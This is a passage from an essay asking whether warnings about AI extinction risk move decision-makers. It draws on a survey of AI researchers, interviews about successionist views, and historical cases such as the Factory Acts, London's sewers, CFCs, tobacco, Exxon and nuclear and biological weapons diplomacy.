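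Field also tested more directly whether explanation works. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

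Some respondents had specific objections to what they read. One compared the forecasts to naively extending a line on a graph, and another complained of drama without evidence. More familiarity with the argument might not have changed their minds, because they were disputing it rather than asking what it meant. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, which may have changed some of their minds.

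If money were the main reason for doubt, people in industry should be clearly less worried than academics. Survey respondents rated their agreement that the risks are overstated on a five-point scale. Those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry group had only about 18 people, so its small difference from academics could be chance. Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to call safety work a waste of time. None of these groups is neutral, since academics also have AI careers to protect and safety researchers have a professional interest in the danger being real.

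The survey doesn't settle whether ignorance or motive matters more. Researchers could test this better by surveying the same people before and after they join an AI company, or by giving officials new evidence and watching what they do, as others have done with legislators and mayors. Ignorance is an especially poor explanation for the behavior of the heads of frontier companies, several of whom have discussed extinction publicly for years.

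### Believing the warning and welcoming the result

The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent a lot of time with people who accept the risk and build AI anyway, and has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), she describes several reasons they give for building it. Many expect enormous benefits if things go well. Many think somebody will build superintelligence regardless and that they can improve the outcome by taking part. Some want to secure money for themselves and their families before AI takes most jobs.

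These reasons may be correct, and earlier calculations showed that a selfish person could accept a fairly high risk without self-deception. But the reasons are also convenient. A researcher who needs to justify a large salary can believe that the race is inevitable without believing that AI is safe, and evidence about the danger doesn't contradict that belief. Status can have a similar effect to money. Sun reports that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which she thinks discourages young people from choosing safety work.

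YonatanK, a commenter on LessWrong, doubts that experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but keep building it believe their own estimate, because almost nobody would knowingly trade away everyone's life. YonatanK adds that when industry leaders repeat such figures, they make it harder for people who quit over the danger to be heard. Doubting their sincerity is understandable, and such doubt probably explains why some of the public dismiss the warnings as marketing. But continuing to build AI doesn't prove that someone is insincere, because a person who expects a much longer life from AI, or thinks a rival will build it anyway, can believe the 10% figure and still carry on.

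A few people resolve the conflict between their fears and their work by deciding that it would be good for AI to replace humans. Critics call this view successionism, and some argue that people adopt it because they need to see themselves as heroes. A developer who thinks the work may end humanity can stop feeling guilty by treating that outcome as progress.

Sun has met people whose views range from indifference about human control to a preference for AI control. One conference participant said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show. Another influential person told her that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" and does not think they are common in the companies.

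Her examples show that people hold these views, but not that the views began as a way of easing guilt. Showing that would require evidence that someone first feared the danger and only later came to welcome it. Sun mentions more intellectual routes to these views, such as the belief that a more intelligent species deserves more. YonatanK points out that the psychological explanation can apply only to the small minority who both work in AI and accept that it could be catastrophic, because no one else has that conflict to resolve.

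Successionists can agree with every estimate of the danger and still carry on developing AI. Unlike denial, which lowers a person's estimate of the risk, successionism makes the catastrophe seem less bad, so a person will accept a higher risk of it. The hope of surviving in a bunker has the same effect. Better evidence of the danger would not change this willingness to accept risk. Sun fears that even a few influential people who think this way can make it harder to agree on policies to keep humans in control.

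## Past warnings to industry: factories, cholera, ozone and oil

Private beliefs are hard to observe, but there are good records of how owners and officials responded to warnings about earlier dangers. Although none of these dangers threatened to kill everyone, they differed in how much of the harm reached the people in charge. Comparing them is therefore a rough test of whether a shared danger makes powerful people act.

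### Factory owners who asked for a law

The Staffordshire pottery owners whose petition Marx cited seem to have accepted an argument against their own practices. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that H. A. Bruce, the minister who brought in a bill on child labour in 1864, described the petition to the House of Commons. The owners had written that early work stunted children's growth and often led to tuberculosis and deformed spines, and that only some employers would ever join a voluntary agreement. Bruce thought this was perhaps the first such campaign that employers had started themselves.

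The harm fell almost entirely on the workers. The potteries employed about 4,500 children aged eight to twelve, many of whom carried newly moulded clay into stoves heated to 120–130°F. Men in Stoke aged 45 to 55 died of lung disease at nearly twice the national rate. A weaker workforce was bad for business in the long run, but the potteries could recruit from the surrounding countryside, so the argument was mostly moral.

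Only a minority of the firms signed the petition. Once a Week, a magazine of the time, counted 26 of the principal firms among the signatories. The district had 180 factories, according to figures published online with *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. Marx dated the petition to early 1863, but the firms probably wrote it earlier, because they had asked for an official inquiry and Parliament appointed one in 1862.

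A law would bind the firms' rivals, and it would also give the firms more power over their own workers. Adult potters hired the children themselves, and many of these potters idled at the start of the week and then worked very long days at the end to make up the time. Employers said they could not stop this without risking unrest. Bruce's bill let employers make rules on cleanliness and ventilation and punish workers who broke them, a power he said they regarded as essential.

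In July 1863 Bruce had told the Commons that the government did not intend to legislate, but he introduced a bill the following year. The pottery owners had asked for a law, but MPs who spoke for the potteries wanted different rules from those in the bill. They wanted to ban work before the age of ten, which was stricter than the bill, but to avoid the Factory Acts' requirement that children spend half the day at school. They preferred the education rules for mines, which school inspectors had found to have little effect. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries anyway.

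### Who gained from the Factory Act of 1833

Thirty years earlier, Parliament had passed the 1833 Factory Act, the first factory law with real enforcement. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited children under thirteen to eight hours of work a day, and created paid inspectors. The five earlier laws had mostly failed because, as Marx complained, Parliament voted no money to carry them out.

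Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large textile manufacturers wanted the Act because it would hurt their competitors. Large mills mostly ran on steam. Smaller mills powered by rivers lost working time to droughts and floods, relied more on children, and needed them to work long hours once the water was usable again. A limit on children's hours would therefore raise the small mills' costs and cut their output. The electoral reform of 1832 had just brought more manufacturers into Parliament. Inspectors later penalized small mills disproportionately.

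That pattern could also have arisen because the small mills broke the law more often. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) finds the theory plausible but unproven, and compares it to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it gave them customers. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* gives more weight to moral campaigning. Campaigners compared mill children to slaves at a time when the anti-slavery movement was strong, and some mill owners joined them.

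An alternative reading emphasizes the gain to employers as a whole. Marx had described the exhaustion of the workforce, and Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, follows the economist Douglass Booth in treating it as a collective-action problem among employers. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1832 that no individual would gain by limiting child labour without some assurance that others would do the same.

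The law did not fully provide that assurance, because the magistrates who heard factory cases were often mill owners. Ertürk argues that organized workers could punish employers who cheated. In his model, complying becomes the better choice once enough other employers comply, and a more credible punishment lowers the number needed. A union that strikes against a cheating employer can therefore help all the employers keep a bargain they want but can't enforce. Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, also describes the Acts as a response to coordination problems, though she includes the incentives of households as well as firms.

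The Act's effect is uncertain. The share of textile workers who were under thirteen fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, according to figures the economic historian Tuttle takes from the factory inspectors' returns. By 1869 it was back above 10%, after an 1844 law had lowered the minimum age to eight. Tuttle reports that fines were small compared with what children earned for their employers, and that many historians credit the later decline of child labour to rising living standards or heavier machinery. The sudden fall after 1833 is hard to attribute to either, so the Act probably had an effect at first.

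In 1864 Bruce claimed that every MP who had spoken against the early Acts now admitted he had been wrong. He was surely exaggerating, but another speaker in the debate agreed that the strongest opponents had recanted. The earlier arguments hadn't persuaded these opponents, and Parliament had passed the Acts without waiting for their agreement. If they did change their minds, it was after living under the law for decades.

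### Cholera and the Great Stink

Cholera comes closer to the self-interest argument because it could kill the people who had to pay to prevent it. It killed about 32,000 people in Britain in 1831–32 and 62,000 in 1848–49. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics starting in London's poor east end would "travel to the west and prove fatal".

Engels agreed in *The Housing Question* that this had moved the rich. He wrote that capitalists could not create disease among workers "with impunity", because it spread to the capitalists and killed them too. Once scientists had established this, philanthropists founded societies, governments appointed commissions, and England, where the rich lived closest to the danger, passed better laws than the rest of Europe.

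But in the same essay Engels mocked the idea that owners need only learn where their interests lie. Emil Sax, an Austrian economist, had written that landlords who let out unhealthy homes didn't know how much they were damaging themselves. Engels answered that such sermons evaporate under the influence of private interest and competition. He seems to have thought that an epidemic in the owner's own street could bring about changes that a lecture could not. Even then he expected little, and judged that England had made hardly any progress towards curing the evils themselves. He was more generous in his 1892 preface to *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*, writing that repeated epidemics had taught the British middle class the "urgent necessity of sanitation" and that the worst abuses had disappeared or become less conspicuous.

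London's politicians had plenty of warning about the state of the Thames. In July 1855 the physicist Michael Faraday dropped pieces of white card into the river and saw them disappear less than an inch below the surface. He wrote to *The Times* that a hot season might soon show how foolish it was to neglect the river. By 1856 the engineer Joseph Bazalgette had drawn up a plan to carry the city's sewage downstream, but officials then argued for two years about where the sewers should end and who should pay.

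In the heat of June 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that staff soaked the curtains of the Houses of Parliament in chloride of lime, and members discussed moving elsewhere. On 15 July Benjamin Disraeli introduced a bill that let London's public works board borrow £3 million and build without waiting for the government to approve its plans, and it became law 18 days later.

London's decision to build new sewers is probably the clearest case of powerful people acting because a danger had reached them. Most of them believed that bad air carried disease, so the smell of sewage seemed like a threat to their lives. Cholera actually spreads through contaminated water, but the sewers helped anyway. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed mostly people in a part of east London that the new system did not yet serve.

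Acting was also unusually easy. Bazalgette's plan was ready, ratepayers would repay the loan over decades, and building sewers would not put London at a disadvantage to rival cities such as Paris. Earlier epidemics had killed far more people than the smell did, but they had not led to the sewers being built. The main change by August 1858 was that legislators could not work in their own building.

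### Sewers or revolution

Outside London, towns often had to change who governed them before they would pay for clean water. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage* that many wealthy Britons supported a wider vote because small electorates encouraged politicians to buy votes with favours instead of building what everyone needed.

Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can promise to divide the money among 51 voters, giving each about £20, or to build a sewer worth £15 to everybody. Promising the money to 51 voters wins the election, although it gives the average voter only £10. If the town has 1,000 voters, dividing the money among a majority gives each of them only about £2, so promising the sewer wins. A rich voter who can't be sure of being among the 51 should therefore want more people to have the vote, even without caring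 about them.

Lizzeri and Persico find some evidence that politicians saw it this way. In 1822 Lord John Russell, a leading reformer, told Parliament that 19 members from boroughs with fewer than 500 people had voted for wasteful projects and one had voted against. Among members from boroughs with more than 5,000 people, 47 had voted for and 66 against. Robert Peel, a Conservative leader, supported the reform of town government in 1835, saying he would have a "direct, personal, pecuniary interest" in seeing a town's money spent on public purposes. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads.

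Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*, think fear of revolution mattered more. In their model, the poor can occasionally threaten to overthrow the rich. The rich can offer them money, but the poor know the rich will have little reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes a promise to keep paying credible, because the rich can't easily take the vote back. Oddly, the model implies that a well-organized working class may be less likely to win the vote. If it can threaten revolution often, the rich will have to keep paying, so their promises are believable even if they don't extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, created a welfare state.

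The British record gives each theory some support. Spending on poor relief fell after 1820 from 2% of national income to less than 1%, which fits poorly with the theory that the rich bought off the poor. But taxes rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and became more progressive. Historians disagree about how serious the danger of revolution was. When the mass protest of April 1848 fizzled out, Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." But Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions elsewhere in Europe that year preceded reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands. Lizzeri and Persico accept that both forces may have worked together.

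Elites act from self-interest in both accounts, so the choice between them matters mostly for what an outsider should do. A reformer could succeed by showing the rich what they would gain if Lizzeri and Persico are right, but would need the threat of mass unrest if Acemoglu and Robinson are.

Even a shared interest in health doesn't affect all elites equally. *Elite Structure and the Provision of Health-Promoting Public Goods* (Krieger, 2020) studied more than 5,000 Prussian politicians and found that health infrastructure improved where landless elites had more political influence relative to landowners.

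### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory. But in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

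The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would have bought them while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year, DuPont called for international limits on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the loss. But DuPont's managers could see that Congress might limit only American companies, which would leave European rivals free to keep selling CFCs, whereas a treaty would bind them all.

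Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century and restrict trade with countries that did not join. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of costs and benefits up to 2165 clearly favored the agreement for the United States. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoided deaths from skin cancer.

| Estimated effect on the US | US cuts CFCs alone | Countries cut under the treaty |
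|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1,363 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefit | $1,342 billion | $3,554 billion |

Even if it had acted alone, the country would have gained about 65 times what it spent. This matches the case in the two-company game where holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the treaty's most important member did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The estimates depend heavily on the value placed on distant lives, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

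The harm could also reach the people deciding, though only mildly. Ronald Reagan, who backed the treaty over objections from some of his own officials, had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985. People have speculated that this made him more receptive, but his economic advisers had also told him that the benefits far exceeded the costs. According to press reports, his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty. Hodel disputed the reports, but the idea is a good example of insulation, since people can protect themselves in these ways while crops remain exposed.

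DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs is the best evidence for persuasion in this case. Three senators had reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the 1975 promise, and early in March 1988 he told them that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty required only a 50% cut, so no existing law forced the company to go further.

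But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it hoped to sell the replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied its strategy in the 1990s, argued that regulation offered DuPont a chance to replace a cheap, ageing product with a more profitable one. That may give its managers too much credit for foresight, because in 1986 they still faced years of expensive development and had no guarantee of beating their competitors. The evidence seems to have determined when DuPont changed course, while the treaty and the prospect of substitutes made the change affordable. DuPont had received much the same warning in 1974, when it had neither a treaty nor the prospect of substitutes, and had kept making CFCs for more than a decade.

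### Tobacco's answer to the mice

Studies of patients linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In late 1953 researchers led by Ernst Wynder reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice caused cancer. In mid-December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide what to do.

Tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and in January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, promised to put people's health above every other consideration, and announced a research committee. For decades the committee helped them argue that the question was still open. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

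Many tobacco executives smoked, so the harm could reach them directly. But an executive who believed the warning could quit smoking and keep selling cigarettes, so the personal danger gave him no selfish reason to change the company. A hostile superintelligence would be different, because no one could escape it by declining to use the product.

Cigarette companies also thought about making a safer product. Hill & Knowlton's notes from December 1953 record a company researcher imagining what his firm could do to the competition with a cancer-free cigarette. Nobody managed to make one. The companies instead sold filtered cigarettes, which reassured customers without removing the danger.

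The Plaza meeting shows that rivals can cooperate. The cigarette companies had been competing with advertisements that hinted at the dangers of other brands, which frightened smokers in general. They agreed to stop attacking each other on health and held a common position for more than 40 years without a law to enforce it. This was easier than jointly limiting sales would have been, because each company profited from public doubt about the dangers of smoking and had little to gain by abandoning the shared position.

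Lawsuits, taxes, warning labels and smoking bans eventually changed the tobacco industry. Some companies then found regulation useful. Around 2006 Philip Morris, the largest of them, pushed for federal oversight of health claims about safer cigarettes. Jane Takes On History notes that this oversight would raise costs for smaller competitors.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top executives that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. In 1978 he wrote that people might have five to ten years before they had to make hard decisions about energy. Exxon fitted a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide and built climate models with academic researchers.

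In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected all the projections they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, very close to what happened. They also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by about 2000.

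In public, Exxon's leaders emphasized doubt. The company belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions. In October 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists.

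As with the bankers who bought houses in 2005, we can't infer what Raymond believed from the good information inside his firm. But he had been given plenty of explanations of the danger, so a clearer one would probably not have changed much.

Nearly every other consideration gave oil executives reason to keep selling oil. Most of the harm would come after they had retired or died, and would fall hardest on people far poorer than them. Oil was almost their companies' whole business, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. No fuel could replace oil at a similar price, and if Exxon had cut production alone, other companies and states would have sold more. Oil companies could also protect their own property. In the mid-1990s, engineers working on a gas project off Nova Scotia for Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian affiliate allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise in their design.

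### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough judgments about the time when each group had to decide.

| Case | Did the harm reach the decision-makers? | Visible proof | Substitutes | Rules binding rivals | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potteries, early 1860s | Slightly, through a weaker workforce | Strong | Partial: older workers and machines | None at first, so they asked for them | Some firms requested a law, then disputed its terms |
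| London's sewers, 1858 | Yes | Very strong | Yes: a finished plan | Not needed | Parliament acted within weeks |
| DuPont and CFCs, 1986–88 | Partly, as members of the public | Strong after 1985 | Close | Expected, then agreed | Supported limits, then ended production |
| Tobacco, 1953 | Only if they smoked | Fairly strong | None that worked | None on sales | Denied the danger together |
| Exxon, 1980s and 1990s | Hardly, in their lifetimes | Weak at first, then growing | Poor | None | Researched the danger, then promoted doubt |

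Whether decision-makers were in personal danger does not predict very well which warnings succeeded. The potters were barely exposed and asked for a law, while warnings failed with tobacco executives who smoked and were among the people most at risk. The availability of substitutes and of rules that bind rivals fits the outcomes better, but companies' own decisions partly shaped those rules. DuPont helped to bring about the treaty that made its decision easier, so counting the treaty as a cause of that decision overstates how well these factors explain it.

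Five cases can't support a general rule. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and most of those combinations do not appear here. In the ozone case, strong evidence, better substitutes and a treaty all arrived within about three years, so we can't tell which of them were needed to change DuPont's position. These cases are also famous because they ended in a striking success or a scandal. Dangers that companies quietly fixed, or that officials never noticed, are seldom written about. A better test would take every industrial hazard that scientists identified in some period and rate the conditions for each one before looking at the outcome.

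Adding just one more case, leaded petrol, can easily upset the pattern. In the 1920s, engineers at General Motors knew that alcohol could stop engines from knocking, but the company chose a lead compound that it could patent. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed the additive and later helped to invent CFC refrigerants, had to take time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In 1924, after workers had died making the additive, he washed his hands in it and inhaled its fumes in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

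## Past warnings to governments: nuclear and biological weapons

Nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to give up a weapon the way Parliament could force the potteries to obey a law. So scientists who feared an arms race had to persuade the leaders themselves, often by arguing that a new weapon endangered the country that built it. Their warnings are the closest precedents for telling a head of state that AI is dangerous, because a nuclear war could kill the leaders too.

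### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, escaped from German-occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far the British and Americans had got with the atomic bomb. He expected their alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin about joint control before anyone used the bomb, and thought control would work only if every country opened its laboratories and factories to inspection.

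In *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr published parts of his July 1944 memorandum. He had appealed to the self-interest of the countries in the lead by warning that "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security".

Bohr had unusually good access. Roosevelt sent him an encouraging message through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, and Churchill saw him in May 1944. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, said in lectures published by The New York Review of Books that Churchill and his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, started bickering and Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr wrote to Churchill afterwards, but Oppenheimer knew of no reply. In August, Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing.

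The following month, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek an agreement on controlling it. Their note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, who wanted to approach Stalin privately, not make a public announcement.

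*Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) supports him. In it, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, recorded a meeting with Roosevelt and Cherwell a few days after the note. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany, and leave Britain and the United States in control of it after the war. The last part is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Roosevelt mostly wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy.

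A clearer explanation might have corrected these mistakes but probably would not have won Churchill over. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he was already planning a British and American atomic monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace. Bush and his colleague James Conant understood the danger well, and estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and factory, but their plan never reached Roosevelt.

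In *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009), Hymans describes how Churchill prevented his own government from discussing whether to use the bomb. The minister in charge of the British project, the ambassador in Washington and Cherwell all had reservations about using it without more diplomacy first. When the minister asked to tell more colleagues about the project, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" on the request. He later claimed in his memoirs that nobody had discussed whether to use the bomb. Hymans calls this disingenuous because Churchill himself had prevented the discussion.

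Churchill did come to appreciate the bomb's power. At the Potsdam summit in July 1945, shortly after the first test, he told his top general that the Allies could now threaten to "just blot out Moscow". One commenter on Leake's post worried that ministers would similarly respond to superintelligence by wanting it.

Churchill later changed his mind. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* dates the change to the early 1950s, when it became clear that both superpowers would soon have the hydrogen bomb. He then pressed for a summit with the Soviet leaders, though in 1954 he also approved a British hydrogen bomb. By then Britain was in much greater danger and no longer had a shared monopoly to protect, so it is hard to know which of these changes persuaded him.

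### The Franck Report

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a fuller case in June 1945, after Germany had surrendered. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues appealed mainly to American safety. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that a larger stockpile would not protect the United States, because an enemy could strike first and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. They calculated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could kill most of the people and destroy most of the industry across 500 square miles.

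The Franck Report argued that the Soviets would be as frightened of losing Moscow and Leningrad as Americans would be of losing their own cities, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. In game theory terms, it described an assurance game. The report argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy trust, and recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

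Franck and colleagues also addressed readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. They argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should avoid using the bomb for as long as possible, because it could build a large stockpile in five or six years while other countries were still unsure that such a weapon worked. This argument might have appealed to a general, but it weakened the case for giving up the American lead by treating that lead as worth extending.

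Franck took the document to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and Stimson may never have read it. The physicist Arthur Compton had attached a note saying that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save.

Four days later, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence and colleagues told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended informing the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand. Oppenheimer signed the recommendations for the panel, but the published version of his lectures mentions only the advice to consult allies, which makes the panel's position look closer to Bohr's than it was.

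The warning did reach senior officials by other routes. Stimson told a committee of advisers in May 1945 that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, replied in effect that there was plenty of time, because he expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build one. James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, wanted to use the American monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, about when Bush and the Chicago scientists had predicted.

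Stimson accepted the danger and still hesitated, which makes him the most interesting of these people for the self-interest argument. After dealing with the Soviets at Potsdam, he doubted that inspections could work in a police state and advised Truman to go slowly. Truman then told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, which Stalin already knew from his spies. The Department of Energy reports that in polls that September, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned also opposed sharing atomic secrets.

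In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviets wanted it to destroy them first. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these negotiations for lessons about AI. They found that radical plans can win wide support when people fear a technology, but that much of the support may be cynical or short-lived. They think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, judged that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had told him about the American one. Bohr could therefore have convinced both Roosevelt and Churchill and still failed to prevent an arms race.

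### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

By 1962, leaders no longer needed physicists to explain the danger of nuclear weapons. That October, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even.

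The two governments set up a direct communications link in June 1963, and in July they took less than two weeks to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. This is fairly good evidence that a frightening experience can lead to an agreement when years of argument have not. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and scientists had been warning about radioactive fallout for even longer.

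But the treaty was also the easiest one available. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, and his negotiators had asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Governments could detect tests above ground from outside the country, so a ban that left out underground tests needed no inspections. The American military chiefs supported it after Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

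Some people drew a different lesson from the crisis. A Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s, though the buildup had started before the crisis and had other causes too.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, presented himself in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) as a consistent voice for restraint and obscured the bargain over Turkey. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had removed evidence of an explicit deal. The historian Sheldon Stern later showed from White House recordings that Robert Kennedy had often favoured tougher action. Readers of the memoir could easily conclude that firmness had ended the crisis, when a concession had helped.

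### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued against biological weapons by explaining how the United States could protect its military advantage, whereas Bohr had asked leaders to share one. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which most countries could not afford. Germ weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale and so to deter a superpower. Meselson argued that by developing them, the United States was showing other countries how to cancel its advantage.

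Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The two had been colleagues at Harvard and ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, notes that Meselson gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research.

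Meselson was one of several influences on the decision. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an urgent review of the programme. The Vietnam War had made the programme unpopular, and Meselson had helped to organize a petition that more than 5,000 scientists signed. A case study summarized by the Virtual Biosecurity Center attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes.

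The evidence of Meselson's own influence is better for a smaller decision a few months later, when Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Meselson alone.

Nixon doesn't seem to have thought he was giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs anyway and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's admirers now treat the decision as an important part of his legacy, but neither he nor Kissinger mentioned it in their memoirs.

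### The Soviet programme

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, making or storing such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organization that supposedly made civilian medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax leak from the Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin,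 the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Meselson, whose advice had helped persuade Nixon, found the story about meat plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. His judgment had therefore been no substitute for inspectors.

Nixon's example evidently didn't convince the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had just hidden their work better. This account makes the Soviet programme sound defensive, so Alibek had some reason to remember it that way. But the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American double agents had been feeding the Soviets false hints of a secret American programme. If so, one part of the US government was undermining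 the trust that another was trying to build.

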